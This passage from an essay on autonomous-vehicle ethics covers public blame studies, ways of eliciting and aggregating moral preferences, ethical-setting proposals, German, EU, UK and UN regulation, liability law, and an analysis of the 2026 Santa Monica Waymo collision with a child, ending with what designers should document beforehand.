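People also blame humans for crashes they couldn't reasonably have prevented. In the second study, participants gave the person inside the fully automated car an average of 33 points for the car's failure to avoid the pedestrian, although that person had no part in driving it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that drivers of partially automated cars receive most of the blame even for crashes they can't reasonably avoid, according to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants in the Delft study,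 *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, pointed to the car's manual, apparently because they thought the driver had agreed to its terms. Only 49 of the 250 participants drove such cars more than rarely, so opinions may change as more people learn how hard the cars are to supervise.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) explain in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that it is fair to hold someone responsible for inattention if attention would have prevented the crash. But if people typically can't react fast enough, this kind of blame wrongly implies that their inattention caused the crash. A designer who wants a failure to be acceptable on examination therefore can't rely on the public's willingness to blame the driver.

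### Is the standard higher for machines?

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared how people judge mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers. In two studies, people took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but still blamed the automated car more. If this is typical, a car that drives exactly as well as a human will seem worse.

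The shared-control research found no such gap when only one party was driving. In its second study, a human driving an ordinary car who failed to avoid the pedestrian averaged 75.7, almost the same as the fully automated car. Both findings might be right, because the shared-control scenarios described plain mistakes, which leave little room for different expectations. When it is debatable whether anyone could have avoided the crash, people may assume that a machine should have.

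In Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), the engineering ethicist Jason Millar argues that the criteria for judging a self-driving car better than a human driver are negotiable. A self-driving fleet could crash less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that an ordinary driver would not, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it dragged a pedestrian. A designer who looks only at crash rates could miss the failures that people find hardest to accept.

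### From a questionnaire to the road

People might choose differently while driving than when they have a minute to read a dilemma, and researchers can test this in a driving simulator. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) describes a virtual driving study in which participants' choices mostly fitted the utilitarian idea of doing the least harm overall. This agrees with what people told Bonnefon and colleagues was moral, but not with the cars they wanted to buy.

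A simulator can show whether people still follow their stated principles when they are under time pressure and have to steer. But nobody can get hurt in one, so it shows little about what people do when their own lives are at stake. It also measures what people would do themselves, which isn't necessarily what they want a car to do. Goodall gives the example of a driver who pushes another vehicle into oncoming traffic to escape a crash. Many people might do this by instinct but would condemn a company that programmed a car to do it.

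Surveys and simulators of this kind usually state or imply what will happen on each path. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios contained no uncertainty. They ask whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Suppose that swerving would give the passenger a 10% chance of serious injury and that staying on course would give the rider a 30% chance. Someone who believes a car should never sacrifice its passenger could accept that swerve, because the passenger would probably avoid serious injury. Answers about scenarios in which someone is certain to die therefore don't show how much risk people would let the car put on its passenger.

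Recordings of real traffic are closer to a controller's ordinary work. The ScenicRules benchmark, for example, compares a ranking of rules with people's preferences between recorded paths. People can judge from a video whether a car passed a cyclist too closely, and a fleet constantly has to choose how much room to leave. But viewers see only what happened, so if the car squeezed past without touching anyone, they may approve of a manoeuvre that would injure a cyclist once in every million attempts.

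Surveys are therefore most useful to a designer for finding rules that people would reject once they knew about them, such as sparing people of high status. Simulators can show which reactions will surprise a passenger, and recordings can help to set distances and speeds. Blame studies can indicate who is likely to be blamed when the design fails. None of these methods can estimate how often each type of crash will happen, so the car still needs its own estimates of risk.

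### Teaching the controller

Goodall proposed introducing human moral judgement into cars in three phases. In the first, the car follows the openly agreed rules described in the previous section. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car brakes and takes evasive action.

In the second phase, a neural network learns from people who watch simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes and rate the possible actions as more or less ethical. They can take as long as they like, so the network learns from considered opinions, unlike one trained to copy drivers in an emergency. The rules from the first phase still apply as limits, and the network chooses an action only when those rules don't determine what the car should do. The third phase adds software that translates the network's reasoning into plain language, so that investigators can find out why the car acted as it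 did and correct it. Goodall compares the process to parents setting limits while their child learns to make moral judgements.

Millan Blanquel and colleagues, whose system is described below, object that braking and evading isn't a feasible solution in a collision when the rules don't determine what the car should do. That seems too harsh. In the earlier example, braking cuts the speed of an unavoidable impact from 50 to 32 km/h, so it is a sensible default when the car has no better reason to do something else.

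The second phase carries more risk. A network trained on too narrow a set of cases can learn principles that nobody intended. Goodall also worries that a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its cars' passengers inside the network, where investigators might find it only by analysing crashes over many years. The plain-language explanations in the third phase would help, but only if they describe how the network actually makes decisions. Goodall notes that extracted rules don't represent every decision accurately and can be too complex to follow.

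#### Finding the weights

A designer can also use people's judgements to set the weights in an ordinary planner, without a neural network. In the cyclist example from the previous section, someone who wants the car to move out instead of passing closely must give equality more than 0.1 times the weight of overall risk.

The researcher can then raise the risk of moving out from 0.006 to 0.008 for each person and ask again. Only someone with a weight of more than 0.3 would still prefer that path. Someone who prefers moving out at 0.006 but not at 0.008 therefore has a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and further questions can narrow the range.

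People aren't good at comparing such small probabilities, so their answers might depend on whether the researcher describes the risks as injuries per million passes or shows the distances on video. If they do, the designer should treat the result as a range and check whether the car's choices differ much between its two ends.

#### Combining people by vote

People will have different weights, so the designer also has to combine them. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a method for driving dilemmas that learns a model of people's preferences and combines the models by voting. A common type of preference model gives each outcome a score *U*, based on features such as how many people the car would hit, and predicts that a person will choose outcome A over outcome B with probability

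*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*U*ᴮ − *U*ᴬ))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73%. The software adjusts the importance of each feature until the predictions fit the person's past answers. It can then predict that person's answer to a dilemma they have never seen, and count everyone's predicted votes.

The method of combining the scores affects the outcome. Suppose two people slightly prefer swerving, by one point each, and a third strongly prefers staying in the lane, by five. The car swerves if it counts votes and stays in the lane if it averages the scores. Voting stops one person with extreme views from dominating, but ignores how strongly someone objects, even if that person belongs to the group the car would hit.

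Researchers can give large language models thousands of driving dilemmas at little cost. If a model's answers matched the Moral Machine averages, this would show that it reproduces what people say in that format, including any problems caused by the wording, but not how it would drive with noisy sensors and a tenth of a second to choose a path. A language model is probably more useful before the car is on the road, for example to generate unusual cases for people to judge.

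### When the majority is prejudiced

Software that learns from people can also learn their prejudices. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Evolution of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a project that collects people's moral decisions and uses machine learning to find patterns in them. He points out that the same project a hundred years ago would have collected much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a century from now may be as critical of today's answers as we are of those. A car that copies current opinion could keep following it after people's views have changed.

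Bigman and Gray make a similar point by imagining a Moral Machine that forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals could reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars. The Moral Machine's own data contain a milder example, in which users tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas, but most favoured equal treatment when they could set a slider.

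One remedy is to keep information such as race and status out of the model, so that it can't learn to use them directly. It might still use something related, such as clothing or neighbourhood, so the designer also needs to test whether the finished car treats groups differently. Goodall's fixed limits are a second safeguard, because they let the designer forbid some distinctions whatever the majority prefers. Updating the model with new judgements every few years would reduce the risk that it keeps applying outdated opinions.

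Somebody therefore has to decide when to overrule the majority, and critics could reasonably ask why the public should be consulted at all. One answer is that the limits rule out only a few choices. Equal respect for everyone doesn't determine, for example, how far a car should move towards oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room, and the people who share the road have a fair claim to a say in that.

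Framing is a more practical problem. If changing a few words in a question lowers support for a rule by 20 points, people may not have a stable opinion about it. The Moral Machine team accept that people's preferences may still be fragmented and inconsistent, and they want researchers to use several methods because each has its own biases. A designer can then give most weight to views that hold when the wording changes, and let people discuss the other questions before answering them again. If opinion remains divided, the designer has to defend the choice on other grounds.

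### Letting owners decide

In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) proposed avoiding the need for agreement by letting the car's user choose from six ethical theories. The car avoids a collision if it can. Otherwise, it evaluates the remaining manoeuvres against the chosen theory and the law.

Each theory ranks the same eight concerns differently. Altruism puts people outside the car first and passengers second, and ethical egoism reverses them. The first priority in the utilitarian setting is to harm as few people as possible. Because of legal limits, the egoistic setting applies only when the same number of people are at risk inside and outside the car, so it doesn't allow the car to sacrifice two pedestrians for one passenger.

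Millan Blanquel and colleagues also describe Contissa and colleagues' proposal for an "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In a continuous version, the user sets how much a passenger's life counts compared with other people's. Suppose that staying on course gives a pedestrian a 15% chance of dying, and that swerving towards a wall gives the passenger a 2% chance. On the impartial setting, the car swerves because the risk is lower. If the user makes the passenger's life count ten times as much, the passenger's 2% risk counts as 20%, which is more than the pedestrian's 15%, so the car stays on course.

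Supporters say that people should be free to decide how their car transports them, and that moral views differ between individuals and cultures. Millan Blanquel and colleagues add that a panel of experts might reach conclusions that the public rejects, as happens in other moral disputes. Letting buyers choose might also make them more willing to accept the car, which would matter if Bonnefon and colleagues are right about how a fixed rule affects sales.

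Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory setting instead, because most people would choose to protect themselves and leave everyone worse off. Suppose that everyone both rides in cars and walks near them. Switching from an impartial car to a self-protective one would cut a person's yearly risk of dying as a passenger from 2 in a million to 1. But if everyone switched, each person's risk from other people's cars would rise from 1 in a million to 4.

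| Your own car | Your risk if other cars are impartial | Your risk if other cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 3 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Self-protective | 2 in a million | 5 in a million |

You are safer with a self-protective car whatever other people choose. But if every car owner chooses one, each owner's risk is 5 in a million instead of 3. People who walk and never own a car lose the most, because their risk rises from 1 in a million to 4 and they have no setting to adjust.

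The freedom argument also seems weak when somebody else bears the risk. Drivers already choose their own speed and following distance, but the law limits both for the sake of others. Legal limits on the knob would reduce the harm but leave the owner less to decide. Bonnefon and colleagues raise another problem for owners, who might share the blame for what the software does if they knowingly chose one version of it.

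A one-way setting would avoid most of these problems. Every car would start from the same impartial default, and owners could accept more risk themselves to protect others, but not the reverse. They could still adjust comfort and travel time, as long as nobody outside the car became less safe. Other passengers would need an exception, since they may not have agreed to the owner's choice. Millan Blanquel and colleagues' deontological setting already gives special protection to children in the car, because a child can't knowingly accept the risk of the ride.

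## What the law requires and how a crash is examined

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, prohibits a car from ranking the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers. Owners therefore could not legally turn such a car's ethical knob towards protecting themselves.

Few laws address unavoidable crashes so directly. Most set a general safety standard and leave a court or regulator to decide after a crash whether the car met it.

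### Rules written for unavoidable crashes

Germany published official guidelines for automated driving early, in 2017. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio issued 20 rules, which are not legally binding. The commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas from arising. If a crash is unavoidable, Rule 7 puts people before animals and property, so the car should hit an empty parked van rather than injure a pedestrian.

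The commission declined to set a standard for choices between one life and another. It explained in Rule 8 that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court can excuse that driver after studying the circumstances, but a programmer must decide years earlier without knowing them.

Rule 9 still prohibits the car from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits designers from offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who don't.

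The German parliament wrote part of this into its act on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021. The act allows Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas, under a human supervisor who need not be in the vehicle. Each vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

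The EU regulation has been in force since 2022 and contains almost the same ban. It also requires the car to take into account how vulnerable nearby road users are. It originally limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard and contains no rule about dilemmas. It requires ministers to issue safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

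The newest rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, which approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date as 24 June. The rules take the form of two instruments because countries approve vehicles in different ways. A UN Regulation serves countries that recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN Regulation as number 185 and reports that negotiators amended the draft's fallback and data-recording requirements shortly before the vote.

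Neither instrument was binding in early October 2026. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation before it enters into force. A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must start its own process for adopting it but doesn't have to finish that process.

The new rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single pass mark for performance. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but the manufacturer and the authority must then settle how a particular car should behave in a crash.

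The United States has no federal rule on how a car must choose in an unavoidable crash. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the states enforce their own traffic laws. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine.

### What the car may take into account

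The German and EU bans apply when the car has to choose between endangering one person and endangering another. They do not stop the car from recognising a child and slowing down. The table shows how a designer could reasonably read them.

| What the car does | Status under the German act and the EU regulation |
|---|---|
| Slows down because it recognises children near the road | Allowed |
| Hits an empty parked car to spare a pedestrian | Allowed, and German law gives human life priority |
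| Treats a cyclist as easier to injure than someone inside a car | Allowed, and the EU regulation expects it |
| Hits an adult to spare a child | Forbidden |
| Hits a 20-year-old to spare a 70-year-old, who is more likely to die | Forbidden |
| Gives less weight to someone who crossed against a red light | Unclear |
| Hits one person to spare three | Unclear |

A car that ignores age, as the fifth row requires, will sometimes choose a path on which more people die. The legislators accepted this so that no car would hit someone because of their age.

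Breaking a traffic rule is an action, so it doesn't clearly fall under "personal characteristics". The responsibility discount in the Munich planner might therefore be legal. But if the software gives less weight to everyone who crosses late, it will often give less weight to people who walk slowly, many of whom are old or disabled.

As with race and status, removing age from the inputs isn't enough. To check for hidden effects, engineers can run the same simulated crash twice, changing only a person's apparent age, and compare the car's paths. If the path changes, they have to find out why. Under the ban, the car's software may predict that a child will run faster or more erratically, but it may not weigh an injury to the child more heavily.

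### Whether the car may count lives

The number of people at risk is not a personal characteristic, so the wording of the German act and the EU regulation does not forbid a car from hitting one person instead of three. German constitutional law complicates the question. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would violate the passengers' human dignity by treating them as mere objects.

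The ethics commission thought that a car might differ from a hijacked plane because the plane's passengers are already identifiable, whereas when an engineer writes a car's software, nobody knows who will be in a crash. It reasoned that programming cars to reduce the number of victims could respect everyone's dignity if it lowers the risk to every road user equally.

Suppose a self-driving car must hit either five people or one, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one who is alone. Each has a 1 in 6 chance of being hit if the car spares the larger group, and a 5 in 6 chance if it spares the single person. All six would choose in advance to have the car spare the larger group.

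The argument fails if the people who are alone are usually the same people. Motorcyclists mostly ride by themselves and bus passengers don't, so a car programmed to save the most lives would repeatedly hit the motorcyclist rather than the bus. Risk would not fall equally for everyone, and motorcyclists would have a reason to reject the rule. The commission's members did not fully agree on the question and called for more work on it.

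Designers can best defend a car that takes the path with the fewest total expected injuries, chosen only from paths that don't endanger an uninvolved person. The car may then steer towards the emptier side of a crosswalk but not onto a pavement. Under this rule, some people will die who could have been saved, and no court has yet confirmed that the law requires it.

### Negligence and defective products

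Countries have different rules about who compensates a person injured by a self-driving car. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the United States, the injured person usually has to prove negligence or a defective product.

To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. US courts often judge the breach by comparing a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent. In a test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, a defendant is negligent if

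*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size.

Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres outside a school adds 5.5 seconds to a trip. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the burden is about 3 cents. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it prevents at least one $100,000 injury in roughly 3.3 million passes. Delays to drivers behind the car would raise the burden, and preventing a more serious injury would raise the benefit.

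This test is easy to apply to a human driver, but a driverless car has no driver who could have been careless. The injured person would have to show that the company was careless in designing, testing or operating the system. The relevant decision could be a weight that one engineer set two years earlier and several others approved.

Product liability law does not require an injured person to show that a particular individual was careless. A product can be defective because it was built wrongly, its design is unsafe or its warnings are inadequate. Every car in a fleet normally runs the same software, so a bad choice in a crash usually falls under design. In many US states, the injured person then has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or prevented the harm.

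That can be difficult when the crash was unavoidable. Suppose a pedestrian's lawyer proposes an earlier swerve. The company can reply that the same setting would cause more head-on crashes elsewhere, and both sides will need experts, simulations and access to the software. Such a case could easily cost more than the compensation for a broken wrist, so people with modest injuries might never sue.

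The EU has made these cases easier to bring. Its 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts this.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

William Widen and Philip Koopman propose a simpler approach, in which the law would treat the automated driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable if the system breached that duty. A jury would ask whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, so nobody would have to examine the code of a car that ran a red light and hit a cyclist.

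The Stanford engineers also start from a duty of care, but they build it into the car's planner, while Widen and Koopman apply it in court. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, a fleet's low crash rate wouldn't excuse a negligent act by one of its cars, just as a human driver who runs a red light can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without a crash.

One objection is that a human standard may be too low for a computer driver, which can watch every direction at once and react faster than a person. Under that standard, the computer driver was not negligent if no human could have avoided the crash, even if an inexpensive software change would have prevented it. But Widen and Koopman's approach doesn't replace product law, so the injured person could still argue that the design was defective.

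The standard need not penalize a company whose cars reduce crashes overall, because total compensation falls along with injuries. If human drivers negligently injure four people over a certain distance and automated cars injure one, compensation falls by about three quarters. The manufacturer pays what remains, in place of drivers or their insurers, and can include that cost in its fares.

The proposal works best where people already know what counts as careful driving. It is harder to apply to the last half second before a crash, when courts tend to forgive human drivers for a poor choice. Giving the company the same leniency would ignore Lin's point that programmers, unlike startled drivers, have time to think.

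### What happened in Santa Monica

The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how these standards apply to a real crash. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest official account so far.

At about 8:30 am, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queueing at the stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, walked towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

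NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which has video from the school and the car, says it was in the queue. This affects how much warning the Waymo had, because a double-parked car during drop-off suggests that someone is getting out, while a queue at a stop sign can look like ordinary traffic. Even so, a careful driver outside a school at 8:30 in the morning would expect some parents to let their children out while they wait.

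The NTSB also confirms that the car had left the 15 mph zone about 40 feet before the impact. At a steady 17 mph, it would have been speeding less than two seconds before it hit her. But it had recently turned from a stop, so it may still have been accelerating.

After the impact, the car stayed in its lane. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi had not paused in this way. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said first responders reported no injuries, and Waymo later told NHTSA that the girl had minor ones.

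NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles after a Waymo car struck a child near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency wanted to know whether the car had been appropriately cautious given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also planned to examine whether the car obeyed speed limits and how it responded after the impact. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

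In September 2026, the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation. It will name a probable cause and recommend changes, but it can't order any. NHTSA can close its evaluation, begin a deeper engineering analysis or press for a recall.

### How the human comparison works

Waymo's 14 mph figure for a human driver comes from a peer-reviewed model, according to the company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The figure is for a fully attentive driver in the same situation.

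Waymo's researchers have published a reference model for such comparisons called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard. The researchers reconstruct the crash and put the model driver in place of the automated system, while the other person moves as before. The model estimates when the driver would notice something unexpected and respond. A child who appears suddenly produces a quicker response than a car that drifts slowly across a line, because the evidence builds up faster. The researchers then apply typical human braking or steering and calculate the speed of any impact.

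The two impact speeds can be used to estimate roughly how much later the model human brakes than the car. At the deceleration assumed earlier, 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human would need 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore begins braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A human who braked less hard would have to react sooner than that to reach 14 mph, so Waymo didn't choose an especially slow driver.

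If the human reacted 0.1 seconds sooner or later, the impact speed would be about 12 or 16 mph, still higher than the car's. So Waymo is probably right that its car hit the girl more gently than a human driver would have, if the human had approached at the same speed. Outsiders can't confirm the 14 mph figure because, as The Robot Report pointed out, the company had not released video of the crash.

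### Why the starting speed decides the result

Waymo's reference to "this same situation" suggests that the model human also approached at 17 mph. Another driver might have slowed down on seeing a school, a line of waiting cars and children on the pavement. The next table changes only the approach speed. As before, it assumes that the girl comes into view 3.6 metres ahead, the automated car brakes at once, and the human brakes just as hard 0.3 seconds later.

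| Approach speed | Automated car hits at | Attentive human hits at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | nearly 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

At the same approach speed, the automated car does at least as well as the human in every row. But a human who approached 4 mph slower than the Waymo, at 13 mph, would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the Waymo did, despite reacting more slowly. A human who approached at 10 mph would have stopped in time.

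The table also shows why comparing both drivers at the same starting speed can mislead. If the Waymo had been going at the 25 mph limit, it would have hit the girl at 19 mph, and the model human would have hit her at nearly 25 mph. The company could still have reported that its car did better than an attentive human, although the girl would probably have had much worse injuries than she did.

These figures ignore the girl's movement. She came from the car's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. A human driver approaching at 12 mph would have reached her path about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo did. At 3 metres per second, she would have run another 0.7 metres by then and might have been out of the car's way.

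For a fair comparison, investigators therefore need a human speed that isn't taken from the automated car. They could measure how fast people drive past the school at drop-off time, but the average might be too lenient because it includes parents who are late for work. Comparisons of whole fleets have the same problem. In *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026), Domonoske notes that the insurance institute found 68% fewer crashes when it compared Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including those behaving very badly. Many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professional drivers or with drivers on good behaviour.

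Britain's careful and competent driver is closer to that standard, and so is the driver a jury would imagine under Widen and Koopman's proposal. Both drivers would have to choose a sensible speed as well as brake promptly. The Waymo braked better than any human could, but it still did not meet the standard if the sensible speed on 24th Street that morning was 12 mph. Waymo's defence is strong if careful drivers pass that school at 17 mph.

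### What the car has to record

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and other data around a crash. It would have been of little use in Santa Monica. Under US rules, a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers the recorder. A 2,200 kg car that hits a 30 kg child at 6 mph changes speed by about 0.1 km/h, and even hard braking does not reach the threshold.

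Automated cars need a second kind of record, showing whether the system or a human was driving. The new UN rules cover this and the monitoring of vehicles after sale, and are expected to give public authorities harmonised access to the data, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. German law goes further in one respect, requiring the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data such as its speed, acceleration, software version and any outside commands whenever there is an accident, a near-accident or an unplanned swerve. Data from near-accidents can reveal a bad priority in the system before anyone gets hurt.

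Speed and braking don't explain why the car chose its path. NHTSA's questions to Waymo give a better idea of what an investigator needs. The agency requested video from 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the system's planned paths, its predictions of other road users' movements, and everyone's speed. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the collision. Other questions covered how Waymo maps school zones and sets the speed for them, how the cars recognise children and groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone.

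A thirty-second recording is long enough to cover the car's approach. If the system predicted that nobody would step out from the queue, the recording should show that. If the system estimated a 2% chance that a child would appear and kept to 17 mph anyway, the dispute is then about whether its designers should have accepted that risk.

NHTSA also wanted to know about every relevant design change from the past three years and any planned for the next 120 days. It has reason to check them closely. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses with flashing lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received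 no citations since March 2026.

### What the public can see

A company that withholds information from NHTSA risks a penalty. In the school-bus investigation, the agency warned Waymo of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to answer promptly and fully, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The public has no similar power to demand answers, and the published copy of Waymo's reply about Santa Monica includes NHTSA's questions but not the company's answers.

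The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA are easier to obtain but also incomplete. In The Machine Record's copy of the Atlanta report, markers replace the day of the crash and the street names, so a reader can learn that a passenger alleged a moderate injury but can't check the junction's layout. The Los Angeles Times used NHTSA reports to show that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and that more than 80% of those in 2026 caused no apparent injuries. But without knowing how many miles the cars drove in the county each year, nobody can tell from those counts whether they became safer.

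Waymo discloses more than its competitors. Domonoske reports that the insurance institute studied only Waymo because no other company had published the data it needed. Companies have an incentive to disclose less, however, because the most open company gives critics the most material.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep trade secrets and video of a child private, but Waymo could let others check its comparison with a human driver without releasing either. It would need to publish the model driver's starting speed, reaction time and braking rate, and how far away the girl was when she first came into view. An independent body could hold the video and confirm that the figures match it.

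### What designers should write down beforehand

After a crash, a company can usually find a reason for what its car did. A reason recorded before the crash is more convincing, because the designers couldn't have adapted it to the outcome. The record also protects them from being judged in hindsight, since a choice that was reasonable on the evidence at the time can still lead to an injury.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed UN Global Technical Regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. The safety case should cover the car's ethical priorities as well as its brakes and sensors.

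Suppose designers are deciding how fast a car should pass a school. Simulations of 10 million passes predict eight collisions with children at 17 mph and three at 12 mph, and the slower speed adds 5.5 seconds to each pass. The designers should record the results for both speeds, the speed they chose and their reasons for choosing it. They should also record how the simulated children behaved, because a model in which nobody runs out from a queue would make 17 mph look safe. Somebody with the authority to change the speed should sign the decision, and the record should state what would reopen the decision, such as two near-misses outside the same school.

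For last-second choices, the record should list the order of the car's priorities, the weights or thresholds behind them, and the alternatives the designers rejected. It should also include cases where the chosen setting does worse. For example, if the designers forbid swerving into the oncoming lane, they should estimate how many pedestrians the car will hit because of that rule and explain why they accept that number. Investigators can then check a plain-language explanation of a particular crash against both the log and the earlier record.

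Company lawyers may advise against writing down these risk calculations. A memo showing that the company expected five more collisions at the higher speed would be powerful evidence for an injured child's family. If the law lets companies decide what to document, a designer who calculates the risk can end up in a worse legal position than one who doesn't. A mandatory safety case removes the advantage of skipping the calculation, provided the authority rejects any case that omits it.
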